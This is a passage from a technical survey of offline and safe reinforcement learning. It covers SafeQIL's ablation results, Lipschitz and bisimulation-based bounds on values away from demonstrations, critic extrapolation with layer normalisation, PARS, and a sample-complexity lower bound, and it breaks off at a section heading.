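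The comparison with SAC-GAIL is the most informative, because it tests whether plain imitation would have been enough. SafeQIL's mean cost was lower on all four tasks, but only by 0.3 to 1.7 standard errors, which is too little to establish an advantage with three seeds. On CarButton1, for instance, the mean cost was 70.11 for SafeQIL (standard deviation 72.96) and 98.15 for SAC-GAIL (standard deviation 81.54). SafeQIL earned more than twice as much reward as SAC-GAIL on PointCircle2, but less on the other three tasks.

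Papadopoulos and Vouros rank methods by the percentage reduction in cost divided by the percentage reduction in reward, both relative to SAC. SafeQIL's ratios are 0.38, 1.71, 0.64 and 0.54, in the order of the table. Based on average performance, it has the best ratio only on PointGoal1. They also calculate the ratio after adding one standard deviation to the cost and subtracting one standard deviation from the reward. SafeQIL then also has the best ratio on CarButton1, with 0.39 compared with 0.34 for SAC-GAIL.

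This ratio is a poor guide to whether a policy is useful. A policy that accomplished nothing, earning no reward and causing no violations, would score 1 because it reduces both by 100%. That score would beat SafeQIL's on three of the four tasks. The ratio also depends heavily on SAC's reward. On CarPush2 that reward was only 1.50, so SafeQIL's drop to −0.62 counts as a loss of 141%.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned all the methods to improve the trade-off between reward and cost, although the problem treats costs as hidden. For SafeQIL, they tuned only the strength of the discriminator's gradient penalty, which they found to be its most important setting, and chose it separately for each task. The learner never received the costs, but someone who could not observe them would be unable to tune it this way and might get worse results than those reported.

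### What the limit contributes

Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the components one at a time on PointGoal1 to find out what each one does. The table gives means and standard deviations across three seeds.

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full SafeQIL | 5.27 ± 1.85 | 34.22 ± 2.71 |
| No limit | 4.34 ± 4.41 | 29.02 ± 14.03 |
| Limit chosen without similarity | 3.74 ± 2.52 | 30.25 ± 19.10 |
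| Estimate always trained towards the limit | −10.62 ± 7.81 | 15.47 ± 8.67 |
| No unfamiliar-state backup | 1.07 ± 0.91 | 44.99 ± 4.95 |
| No familiar-state backup | 2.67 ± 1.78 | 15.42 ± 13.81 |
| No demonstration backup | −3.71 ± 1.00 | 8.41 ± 3.76 |

The limit did not reduce average cost in this experiment. Mean cost was 5.2 points lower without it, but this difference is only 0.6 standard errors, too small to show that the limit does harm. Consistency between seeds changed more. The standard deviation of the cost was about five times as large without the limit, and seven times as large when the choice of limit ignored similarity.

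Three seeds also give only a very rough measure of spread. If costs were normally distributed and the limit had no effect on variability, a ratio at least as extreme as the one seen without the limit would occur about 7% of the time, and one at least as extreme as that seen for the version without similarity about 4% of the time. These results suggest that similar anchors make training more stable, but the evidence is not strong, particularly because it comes from one task.

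The safety penalty for unfamiliar states has a clearer effect on average cost. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the unfamiliar-state backup that contains the penalty but kept the limit, the cost rose from 34.22 to 44.99, close to unconstrained SAC's 49.15. The limit by itself therefore did little to keep the agent away from high-cost states. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the penalty already brought the least familiar state's estimate below the limit.

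Without the maximum in its loss, SafeQIL always trains the estimate towards the limit, which raises low estimates as well as reducing high ones. Suppose φ is 0.1, the limit is 1.9, and an action has a combined target of −3 because it leads further from the demonstrations. The full method leaves that estimate at −3, but the version without the maximum raises it to −0.68, which brings the estimates for good and bad actions closer together. Papadopoulos and Vouros similarly explain the collapse in reward by saying that the critic can no longer distinguish how safe different states are. MCQ's target has the same weakness in principle.

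The altered version and the versions without the familiar-state or demonstration backup all had a lower cost than the full method, but they also earned less reward, so none is a better policy overall. Without the demonstration backup, cost fell to 8.41 and reward to −3.71, which Papadopoulos and Vouros interpret as a policy that learned only to avoid risk. Removing this backup also weakens the basis for the limits, because they come from the values of demonstrated actions and the critic no longer trains directly on those actions.

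The comparisons do not fully isolate the components, because Papadopoulos and Vouros retuned the gradient penalty for the altered versions. Its coefficient was 0.01 for the full method and 0.05 for the version without similarity. Retuning gives each version a fair chance to perform well, but it also changes the discriminator, which sets both the safety penalty and the weight on the limit. Part of the difference in spread could come from that change.

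Papadopoulos and Vouros identify the method's main weaknesses as the coverage and quality of the demonstrations, errors in the discriminator, and the simple way it chooses an anchor. Adding demonstrations may not fix these weaknesses, since most of the tested methods tended to get worse as the number of demonstrations grew. A poor anchor can make the limit too high or too low, and the discriminator can give that limit too much or too little weight. Both errors are most likely in states far from the demonstrations, where the critic's information is also least reliable.

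## How far a bound reaches from the data

SafeQIL copies the anchor's value to an unfamiliar state without adjusting it for distance, so a state almost identical to s2 and one that only vaguely resembles it both get a limit of 1.9. The demonstrations alone justify neither limit, because they are compatible with any value at a neighbouring state unless something restricts how quickly values change. Values can change sharply over a short distance, as when a robot 1 cm from the edge of a ledge moves 2 cm forward and falls.

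### Intervals from a limited rate of change

A value function V is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if, for any two states s and s′,

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ L × d(s, s′),

where d is a distance between states. The choice of distance matters a great deal and is the subject of the next section. If a demonstrated state has value v and a new state lies at distance d from it, the two values differ by at most Ld, so

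v − Ld ≤ V(new state) ≤ v + Ld.

With v = 1.9, L = 2 and d = 0.1, the new state's value lies between 1.7 and 2.1. Each demonstrated state gives such an interval, and the value must lie in all of them, so the combined interval runs from the largest lower limit to the smallest upper limit. The table also uses L = 2.

| Demonstrated state | Value | Distance to new state | Lower limit | Upper limit |
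|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 2.71 | 0.4 | 1.91 | 3.51 |
| s2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| s3 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| Combined | | | 1.91 | 2.1 |

The nearest state, s2, gives the upper limit, but the lower limit comes from s1, which is four times as far away, so a method that uses only the nearest state would miss the lower limit from s1. If the largest lower limit exceeded the smallest upper limit, either L would be too small or the demonstrations would contradict each other. A later section covers this case.

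The interval from a single state has width 2Ld, so it becomes less informative as the distance d grows. The upper limit from s2 rules out a false value of 5 only within a distance of (5 − 1.9)/2 = 1.55. Beyond a distance of 4.05, this upper limit exceeds 10, the limit that the reward range already gives. Doubling L halves both distances.

In a deterministic world, the optimal value of s2 is at least 1.9, so the lower end of the interval, 1.7, is also a lower limit on the optimal value of the new state. The upper end, 2.1, limits only what the demonstrator's behaviour would earn from the new state. If the untried action in s2 is worth 5, the optimal value of the new state could be as high as 5.2.

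Demonstrations can show that a proposed Lipschitz constant L is too small, but not that it is large enough. If two demonstrated states s1 and s2 are 0.45 apart and their values differ by 0.81, L must be at least 1.8. Values could still change more steeply somewhere between them, which would require a larger L.

### A lower bound from joined transitions

In *A Cautious Approach to Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues (2010) built an offline algorithm on this kind of assumption. They consider deterministic environments with a finite set of actions, a fixed number of steps T and an undiscounted sum of rewards. They also assume that the designer knows two constants, L_f and L_ρ. When the same action is taken in two states, the next states are at most L_f times as far apart as the original states, and the rewards differ by at most L_ρ times the original distance.

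A constant for the values follows from these two. Suppose two identical robots start a distance d apart and take the same actions. Their first rewards differ by at most L_ρd. They are then at most L_f d apart, so their second rewards differ by at most L_ρL_f d, and so on. Over N steps, their returns differ by at most L_N × d, where

L_N = L_ρ(1 + L_f + L_f² + … + L_f^(N−1)).

With L_ρ = 1 and N = 25, this constant is 9.3 if L_f is 0.9, 25 if L_f is 1, and 472 if L_f is 1.2. When small differences in position grow over time, a demonstration therefore provides little information about the long-run return from states even slightly away from it. Discounting replaces L_f with γL_f in the formula, so in a task without a fixed end the constant is finite only if γL_f is below 1.

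To bound the return of a planned sequence of actions, the algorithm picks one recorded transition for each step, with the same action as the plan. The transitions may come from different recordings, so there can be a gap between the end of one and the start of the next. The bound adds up the recorded rewards and subtracts a penalty for each gap:

return ≥ sum over steps t of (r_t − L_(T−t) × gap_t),

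where t runs from 0 to T − 1, and the first gap is the distance from the starting state to the first transition. The table shows an example with three steps and L_f = L_ρ = 1.

| Step | Recorded reward | Gap before the step | Penalty per unit of gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total | 3 | | | 2.5 |

The proof handles the gaps one at a time. The three-step return from the real starting state is at most 3 × 0.1 below the return from the start of the first recorded transition. The recording gives the exact reward and end point of that transition, and the same argument applies to the two remaining steps. Earlier gaps lower the bound more because they can affect more of the later rewards.

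When all the transitions come from one demonstration, in order and from its own starting state, every gap is zero and the bound equals the recorded return. The method therefore extends the lower bound described earlier. It can switch between demonstrations anywhere, with a penalty for the gap, while Hoppe and Toussaint's graph allows a switch only where demonstrations share exactly the same state.

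### Searching for the best guaranteed plan

Fonteneau and colleagues choose the plan with the highest bound. With four actions and 25 steps there are about 10¹⁵ plans, too many to check one by one, so they use a search like the Viterbi algorithm. It goes through the steps in order and, for each recorded transition, keeps only the best chain that ends with it. The running time is proportional to the number of steps times the square of the number of transitions.

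How close the bound comes to the true return depends on how densely the data cover the states. Let α be the largest distance from any state to the nearest recorded use of any given action, which is roughly the radius of the largest unvisited region. For any plan, the best bound is at most Cα below the true return, where

C = T × L_ρ + (1 + L_f)(L_1 + L_2 + … + L_T).

In the three-step example, C is 3 + 2 × 6 = 15, so with α = 0.1 the bound is at most 1.5 too low. If Cα is smaller than the difference between the best return and the next-best, the algorithm always finds an optimal plan.

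Making α small everywhere is rarely practical. If a state has k coordinates, each ranging from 0 to 1, keeping every state within 0.1 of a recorded one takes at least 5ᵏ recorded states, which is 25 for two coordinates and almost 10 million for ten. But Cα is a worst case over all states. The bound for a particular plan depends only on the gaps along its chain of transitions, so it can be tight near a demonstrated path even when most of the state space is unvisited.

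### The puddle experiment

Fonteneau and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that moves around a plane in steps of 0.1. A puddle with large negative rewards lies between the robot's starting point and an area of high reward. They compared the algorithm with fitted Q-iteration, a standard offline form of Q-learning, which here used randomised decision trees to estimate values.

When the recorded transitions covered the whole area on a fine grid, both the cautious algorithm and fitted Q-iteration led the robot around the puddle. Fonteneau and colleagues then removed the transitions with highly negative rewards. The cautious algorithm still led the robot around, but fitted Q-iteration sent it straight through the puddle, because it estimated the missing values from the harmless transitions nearby. Demonstrations by careful people would also lack transitions with highly negative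 rewards.

The experiment supports the algorithm's choice of plan much more than its guaranteed return, which Fonteneau and colleagues call "rather conservative". In their published settings, the starting point is 0.017 from the nearest recorded position, and every move ends at least 0.0015 from the start of the next recorded transition. They set L_ρ to about 1.37 million, so the gaps over 25 steps lower the guaranteed return to about −1.2 million, although no 25-step plan in this task can have a return below about −23,000.

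Much of this comes from setting the constant L_ρ nearly 80 times larger than necessary. The reward function specified in the paper changes by at most about 17,500 per unit of distance. Even with L_ρ set to 17,500, the guaranteed return would be about −15,000.

The plan was still good because the penalties are almost the same for every route that stays on the grid, so the rewards determine which of those routes the algorithm chooses. Crossing the hole requires a slightly longer jump, and the constants are so large that even this small difference adds a penalty greater than any reward could offset. For the same reason, the algorithm would avoid a harmless shortcut that nobody had recorded.

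### Upper limits, luck and the exact worst case

Fonteneau and colleagues note that similar reasoning gives upper bounds. Adding the gap penalties instead of subtracting them gives an upper bound on a plan's return, and the highest such bound over all plans is a true upper bound on the optimal return. Unlike the limits in MCQ, ILQ and SafeQIL, this bound doesn't require the demonstrator to have acted well. But the method needs every action to appear in the data at least once. If the action untried in s2 was never taken in any other state either, the data contain no transition from which to bound its value.

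The method also depends on the environment being deterministic. In the earlier gamble, the search for the highest-reward transitions would find a recorded win and report a guaranteed return of 10 for an action worth 1 on average. The guarantee also fails if the constant is too small, but a constant large enough to be safe can make the guarantee useless, as the puddle experiment shows.

The bound is lower than the assumptions require because it treats each gap separately. The ideal version, defined by Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues in *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, considers every environment that agrees with the recorded transitions and respects the two constants, and looks for the plan with the highest return in the worst of them. The paper reduces this to a search over possible trajectories and rewards, but that problem is non-convex, so standard solvers can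 stop at a local minimum and overestimate the worst-case return.

Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues (2012), in *Min Max Generalization for Two-stage Deterministic Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the exact problem is NP-hard even with two steps, so a fast method for every case almost certainly doesn't exist. The worst possible reward for the first step is easy to compute. It is the largest of r − L_ρd over the recorded uses of the action, which is the rule of keeping the largest lower limit. The second step is difficult because it requires finding where the robot would land in the worst environment. Each recorded use of the first action restricts the robot's next position to a ball around a recorded end point, and the worst position is the point in the overlap of these balls where the second action could earn least.

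They also give two approximations that run in reasonable time and produce bounds at least as high as the original algorithm's. On a simple two-dimensional problem with up to 450 randomly placed transitions, the better approximation gave much tighter bounds on average and led to better plans. When the transitions lay on a regular grid, the bounds were again tighter, but the chosen plans had the same returns. These approximations cover only two-step tasks, so they do not help with a robot that acts for hundreds of steps.

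### What neural networks do beyond the data

Most offline methods use a neural network as the critic and set no Lipschitz constant, so the critic's outputs away from the data depend on the network's structure and training. These networks usually use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Far from the training data, such networks are almost linear.

Suppose a motor accepts torques from −1 to 1, but the demonstrations in some state use only torques up to 0.5. If the critic's estimate rises from 1.5 at a torque of 0.4 to 1.9 at 0.5 and keeps rising at the same rate, it reaches 3.9 at a torque of 1. An actor trained on this critic would choose the maximum torque.

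*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) links this to how training updates spread. In a standard network, an update at one input can change the output more at extreme inputs than at the training point itself. Raising the values of recorded actions during training can therefore raise the values of extreme actions even more, which contributes to the cycle of rising targets described earlier.

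Layer normalisation limits this effect. It shifts and rescales the outputs of a hidden layer so that, taken together, they have a fixed average and spread. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, show that this puts a cap on the critic. The Q-value is the product of the last layer's weights w and the normalised outputs after they pass through ReLU units. ReLU cannot make the list of outputs longer in the geometric sense, so if normalisation fixes its length at 1,

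|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

for every state and action, however far from the data. With the usual definition of layer normalisation, the length is √n for a layer of n units, so for 256 units the cap is 16‖w‖ before any learned rescaling.

Unlike the limits in earlier sections, this cap does not come from the demonstrations. Training has to make ‖w‖ large enough to represent the demonstrated values, but nothing keeps the cap close to them. If the targets rise, the weights can grow and raise the cap. Layer normalisation therefore prevents unlimited extrapolation for any fixed weights, but it does not ensure that untried actions rank below recorded ones.

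Ball and colleagues found that layer normalisation removed the diverging Q-values they had seen on complex tasks. Their agent was learning online, with half of each training batch taken from earlier recordings. They consider it an advantage that layer normalisation leaves the agent free to explore, but that freedom is a weakness offline. Still, *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that using layer normalisation in the critic of TD3+BC made offline training faster and more stable, in tests on two locomotion datasets with three seeds each.

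### Making values fall outside the data

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) tested whether layer normalisation is enough. It trained critics on recorded actions only, then found the action to which each critic assigned the highest value in each state. The table gives the average size of these actions as a fraction of the largest possible size.

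| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued, no normalisation | Highest-valued, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, medium quality | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Hand with pen, partly imitated data | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small ant maze, varied data | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Largest ant maze, varied data | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With or without normalisation, the action the critic rated highest was almost always at the edge of the possible range. Linear extrapolation would produce this pattern, but actions at the edge can sometimes be the best ones, and the table does not show how much reward these would have earned.

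The paper's algorithm, PARS, adds two changes to TD3+BC. The first multiplies all rewards by a large constant while using layer normalisation. The scaling does not change which policy is best, but it makes small differences between inputs matter more to the training error, so the network has to learn finer distinctions. Updates at recorded actions then affect distant actions less, so the values of those distant actions stay closer to the network's initial output of about zero. This helps when the recorded values are positive, but if every step has a reward of −1, the recorded values are negative and an estimate near zero would be too high.

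In a small regression test, a network learned the function c × (distance from the centre) from points inside a circle of radius 0.5. Without normalisation, its predictions rose steeply outside the circle. With normalisation and c = 1, they were still higher outside than inside, but with c = 100 they became noticeably lower.

The function being learned keeps rising outside the circle. It reaches 1.41c at the corner of the test area, compared with at most 0.5c anywhere in the data, so the more cautious network is further from the truth there, although the paper describes its caution as reducing overestimation. This is the same choice as capping the untried action in s2 at 1.9 when it might be worth 5.

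The second change penalises actions that the system cannot perform. PARS trains the critic to give them the lowest possible value, r_min/(1 − γ) multiplied by the reward scale, starting at 100 to 1,000 times the real limits. In the motor example, suppose the lowest reward is −1, γ is 0.9 and the reward scale is 1. The critic would then learn a value of −10 at a torque of 100. A straight line from 1.9 at a torque of 0.5 to −10 at 100 passes through 1.84 at a torque of 1, just below the demonstrated value. The critic can thus interpolate towards low values without PARS directly penalising any action the motor can take. A network's estimate could still rise just past a torque of 0.5 before it falls, which is one reason to combine the two changes.

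The paper reports better results than earlier leading methods on D4RL, both offline and in later fine-tuning, with an especially large lead in the largest ant maze. PARS can also train four or ten critics and use the lowest estimate to improve the policy offline, so the two changes may not account for all of that lead. PARS deals only with unfamiliar actions. Unfamiliar states would need their own penalty, and it is less obvious which states are impossible than which actions are.

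### Interpolation is easier than extrapolation

Some methods treat an unfamiliar action according to where it lies relative to the data. The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages. For recorded torques of −0.5 and 0.5, it is every torque from −0.5 to 0.5. *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (2022) found that deep critics make relatively small errors inside the convex hull of the training data and larger ones outside it. Its algorithm, DOGE, extends TD3, the algorithm underlying TD3+BC, with a constraint on distance from the data, so the policy can use unrecorded actions where interpolation is likely to work. On most D4RL tasks, DOGE outperformed earlier methods that do not learn an environment model.

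*Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) applies the same idea to value penalties. It lowers the values of actions too far from the data to estimate properly, but not of those the network can probably interpolate. CQL, by contrast, also lowers the values of actions close to the data. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) extends the trusted region slightly beyond the convex hull of the data.

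A critic's estimates can still be wrong inside the hull. If one driver steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, driving straight ahead lies between their actions, so a critic that interpolates between the two good values would rate it highly even though it leads to a collision. Interpolation works only if values change smoothly between the recorded points, which is again an assumption about the task.

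### Why good coverage and the right function are not enough

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the problem can remain even when the data covers everything that matters and the critic can represent the correct values. The coverage condition, concentrability, requires that no policy visits any state-action pair more than C times as often as it appears in the data. The second condition, realizability, requires the learner's candidate functions to include the correct value function. Even when both hold, with C at most 16 and only two candidate functions, the number of samples that any algorithm needs can grow without limit as the number of states grows.

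The proof uses a task in which only one decision matters. From the starting state, action 1 leads to a known reward of about 3/8 per step. Action 2 leads to a random state in a hidden subset of many intermediate states. From there, the system moves either to final state X, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, or to final state Y, which gives none. Intermediate states outside the subset can't be reached from the starting state, and they lead to Y or to a third final state, Z. The learner has to decide which of two possible versions of the task it is in.

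| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate states that action 2 can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Recorded moves ending in X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Average reward per step after action 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Better action | 1 | 2 |

The dataset samples all the intermediate states equally, including the unreachable ones, and records where each sampled state leads. The overall proportions are identical in the two worlds, so to tell the worlds apart from these records, the learner would have to observe the same intermediate states repeatedly, which becomes less likely as their number grows. Rewards at Z would also distinguish the worlds, but the data contain none, and the coverage condition permits this because no policy can reach Z. The additional data from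 unreachable states therefore make the problem harder.

The theorem gives only a weak practical estimate of how much data is needed. With a million states, the proof rules out success only for datasets of up to about five samples. The theorem matters because the number of samples required keeps growing with the number of states, so no guarantee based only on these two conditions can hold for arbitrarily large state spaces. In a second theorem, Foster and colleagues show that the difficulty remains when real policies generate the data. The number of samples must then grow with the number of states, or exponentially with C or with 1/(1 − γ).

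Smoothness would not help here, because the data do not provide a reliable value at any intermediate state. Within each world, these states all have exactly the same value, so a Lipschitz constant of zero would be correct for them, and a reliable value at any one of them would determine the rest.

The result depends on randomness in the environment, and Foster and colleagues note that the two conditions are enough when the environment is deterministic. Their theorems also assume that the data consists of separate transitions, and the paper leaves open whether whole trajectories would avoid the problem. In their example, a few dozen complete runs that start with action 2 would show whether it leads to X a quarter or half of the time. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* later showed that trajectories do avoid the problem when values are linear in known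 features, though the data must still have good coverage.

Demonstrations are complete trajectories, but they rarely meet the coverage condition. If every demonstrator in this task chose action 1, the learner would have no information about action 2, however many demonstrations it received.

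## Choosing the measure of similarity

A limit such as v + Ld is only as reliable as the distance d, and demonstrations do not come with one, so the designer has to choose it. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, judge a measure of similarity by whether states that it places close together also have close values. In the strict form of this test, some constant K must satisfy

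|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ K × d(s, t)

for every pair of states s and t. This is the Lipschitz condition again, now used to accept or reject a distance. Two states at distance zero must have exactly the same value.

A useful measure passes the test and also keeps distances small wherever values are similar. A measure that places all different states at distance 1 passes whenever values have a limited range. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, values lie between 0 and 10, so K = 10 is always large enough. But the limit from s2 is then 1.9 + 10 = 11.9 for every other state, which rules out nothing because no value exceeds 10. At the other extreme, a measure that places all states at distance zero passes only if every state has the same value.

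### Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and the discriminator

Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, works badly near walls. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a charging point, which ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. On one side of a thin wall, the robot arrives on its next step, so the value there is 1. On the other side, 2 cm away, it needs 20 extra steps to go around, so the value is 0.9²⁰ = 0.12. K must be at least 0.88/0.02 = 44 per metre to allow this difference. With this constant, the upper limit on the value 5 cm from a demonstrated state is 2.2 above the demonstrated value, although no value in this task exceeds 1.

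A smaller constant would give informative limits on open floor but wrong ones at the wall. With K = 1, a demonstration from the far side would set a limit of 0.14 on the near side, where the true value is 1. If the far side is the top of a staircase, the safe state next to it would give that hazardous state a loose limit of 1.02. Euclidean distance also depends on the choice of units. Recording a joint angle in degrees instead of radians multiplies differences in that angle by about 57.

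Cosine similarity, which SafeQIL uses to select its anchor, ignores magnitude. If two sensors measure the distance to nearby hazards, readings of (1, 1) and (10, 10) have a similarity of 1, even though the hazards are ten times nearer in the first state. No choice of K can correct this, because the measure cannot distinguish the two states. Cosine similarity can also be low for states that are almost the same. Positions 1 cm to the left and right of the origin, (−0.01, 0) and (0.01, 0), have a similarity of −1, the lowest possible.

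A discriminator has a different limitation, because it reduces each state to a single number. An output of 0.9 means a state looks familiar, but the state could resemble s1, with a value of 2.71, or s3, with a value of 1. SafeQIL therefore needs a second measure to choose the anchor. In future work, Papadopoulos and Vouros plan to replace that second measure with a search for the closest demonstration that uses learned state descriptions reflecting the task.

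### The bisimulation metric

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. This definition is too strict for practical use. If an action reaches a goal with probability 0.50 from one state and 0.51 from another, the states are not bisimilar, although their values are almost equal. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance, the bisimulation metric. In a deterministic world it satisfies

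d(s, t) = max over actions a of (|r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γd(s′, t′)),

where s′ and t′ are the states that a leads to from s and t. The distance appears on both sides of the equation, so an algorithm starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they settle.

The table applies the formula to the three-state demonstration, on the assumption that the recorded action is the only one available.

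| Pair of states | Difference in reward | Next states | Distance | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s3 and the end of the task | 1 | both the end | 1 | 1 |
| s2 and s3 | 0 | s3 and the end | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| s1 and s2 | 0 | s2 and s3 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

All three demonstrated states earn a reward of 1, so they would look identical if we compared only immediate rewards. The metric separates them because different amounts of reward follow each state.

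When next states are random, the formula replaces d(s′, t′) with the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the goal and a failed attempt are 1 apart, the next-state distributions for the states with success probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 are 0.01 apart. When γ is 0.9, this adds only 0.009 to the bisimulation distance between the two states.

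### Turning the metric into a limit

The metric bounds the difference in optimal value, and the proof works by comparing the two states after the same action. Let a be the best action in s. It may not be the best action in t, so V*(t) is at least Q*(t, a). In a deterministic world, therefore,

V*(s) − V*(t) ≤ r(s, a) − r(t, a) + γ(V*(s′) − V*(t′)).

If the values of s′ and t′ differ by at most d(s′, t′), the right-hand side is at most |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γd(s′, t′), which is at most d(s, t) by definition. The induction can start from a task with no steps left, where all values and distances are zero. Each added step preserves the inequality, and in the limit it holds for tasks of any length. Swapping s and t gives the same bound in the other direction. The argument extends to random next states because the average values under two distributions differ by at most the Wasserstein distance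 between the distributions.

A new state s therefore has the limit

V*(s) ≤ V*(t) + d(s, t)

for every demonstrated state t, and the smallest of these limits is the tightest. The designer does not have to guess a Lipschitz constant, because the metric already measures distance in units of return. Ferns and colleagues use a different scale in their examples. They multiply the reward difference by 1 − γ, which keeps distances below 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so on their scale the limit is V*(t) + d(s, t)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.02 then allows a difference of 0.2 in value.

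Demonstrations supply returns, however, not V*(t). As with the Lipschitz intervals, only the lower limit then holds for the new state's optimal value, and only in a deterministic environment. A version of the metric for a fixed policy compares the rewards and next states that the policy would produce, without taking a maximum over actions, and bounds the difference in that policy's values between two states. Applied to the demonstrator's policy, it gives an upper limit on the return the demonstrator would get from the new state, which is a weaker claim than an upper limit on the optimal value.

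Even a perfect metric gives little protection against hazards, because distances are never negative and so the upper limit cannot fall below the anchor's value. In the running example, no new state can get a limit below 1 from the three demonstrated states. A hazardous state worth −5 would need an anchor nearly as bad for its limit to be close to its value, and careful demonstrators do not record such states. The metric is still better than Euclidean distance at the staircase, because it places that state far from the demonstrated states instead of close to one, which indicates that the demonstrations provide little information about it.

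### How the metric compares with alternatives

Le Lan and colleagues compared six measures on 100 randomly generated tasks, each with 200 states and 5 actions. They revealed the optimal values of some states and gave every other state the value of its nearest revealed neighbour, much as SafeQIL copies a limit from its anchor. They repeated this 50 times per task with different revealed states, then did the same for the Q-values of individual actions. The table leaves out the strict bisimilarity relations, which separated most states from each other and did poorly on both tests.

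| Measure | Bounds differences in | Copying state values | Copying Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation metric | V* and Q* | Worse than the next two | Third |
| Lax bisimulation metric | V* only | Best | Failed |
| Largest difference in Q* | V* and Q* | Second | Best |
| Largest difference in Q-values over 50 sampled policies | V* and Q*, approximately | Worse than the previous two | Second |

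Le Lan and colleagues conclude that the original bisimulation metric is too conservative because it separates states that differ in any action, including actions no sensible policy would take. The lax bisimulation metric lets an action in one state match a different action in the other. If an obstacle is on the left in one state and on the right in its mirror image, the lax metric can treat the two as equivalent by matching a right turn with a left turn. A limit that applies to every action in an unfamiliar state, like SafeQIL's, needs only a bound on V*, so the lax metric would be enough. Using the lax metric to copy the demonstrator's action would be dangerous, because the copied action could steer into the obstacle.

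The random tasks probably favour the lax metric. Their action labels are arbitrary, so "action 3" in one state is unrelated to "action 3" in the next, whereas the same motor torque usually has similar effects in neighbouring states. The tasks also have no physical layout. The test copied values without adding any distance, so it shows how well each measure picks a neighbour, not how tight the limit V*(t) + d(s, t) would be.

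The difference in Q* did well partly because it uses the very values the critic is meant to estimate. Anyone who could compute it would not need a limit. Le Lan and colleagues suggest approximating such measures from learned value functions, but offline this would build the critic's errors into the distance. Suppose the critic wrongly assigns 5 to a new state and correctly assigns 1.9 to s2. The distance between them is then 3.1, so the limit is 1.9 + 3.1 = 5 and does not rule out the wrong value.

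Castro and Precup (2010), in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, had already found the metric pessimistic when they used it to transfer actions from a small solved task to a larger one. Variants designed to be less pessimistic transferred actions better. Within a single task, the bound on Q* also limits the loss from copying an action. The best action in t is worth at most d(s, t) less in s, and V*(s) is at most d(s, t) above V*(t), so copying that action to s loses at most 2d(s, t) relative to the best action in s. If the distance is 0.1, a system can lose up to 0.2 by copying one action, and up to 0.2/(1 − γ), or 2 when γ is 0.9, by copying at every step.

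### What offline data leave out

These comparisons relied on complete knowledge of each task. Calculating d(s, t) requires the reward and next state for every action in both states, but demonstrations usually contain one action for t and none for a new state s.

Skipping the missing actions is unsafe. Suppose the recorded action earns 1 and leads to s3 from both s2 and another recorded state, u. A distance based only on recorded actions is zero, which gives u a limit of 1.9. But if an untried action ends the task with a reward of 5 in u and 0 in s2, the true distance is 5 and the correct limit is at least 6.9. The optimal value of u is 5, which is above the limit of 1.9. Leaving actions out of a maximum can only lower it, so incomplete data make distances too small and the limits too low.

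The fixed-policy version needs only the demonstrator's action in each state, so the record is enough to compare two demonstrated states in a deterministic world. Comparing a new state also requires predicting what the demonstrator would do there and what would follow. A learned model of the environment could supply the prediction, but the limit would be wider. If the model predicts every next state correctly but its rewards are off by up to 0.05, the distance can be wrong by 0.05/(1 − γ), or 0.5 when γ is 0.9. Errors in the predicted next states would add to this.

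SafeQIL's online agent has more information because it observes a reward and next state for each action it takes in an unfamiliar state. The algorithm could therefore compare these outcomes as well as sensor readings when it chooses an anchor.

Even with complete data, computation is a further obstacle. With 200 states and 5 actions, one round of the formula requires 99,500 Wasserstein calculations. When γ is 0.9, reaching an accuracy of 0.01 on the scale that Ferns and colleagues use takes 44 rounds, or about 4.4 million calculations. They also tried a faster metric that ignores how similar two groups of next states are and counts only how much probability differs between them. On a grid of 25 cells, it ran 100 to 10,000 times faster. But with γ = 0.9, the metric jumped abruptly from merging no states to merging all of them as they relaxed the tolerance for merging similar states.

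*Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extended the definition to continuous states, such as joint angles. A robot has too many possible states to compare every pair, so practical methods train a neural network to approximate the distance.

### Learned distances

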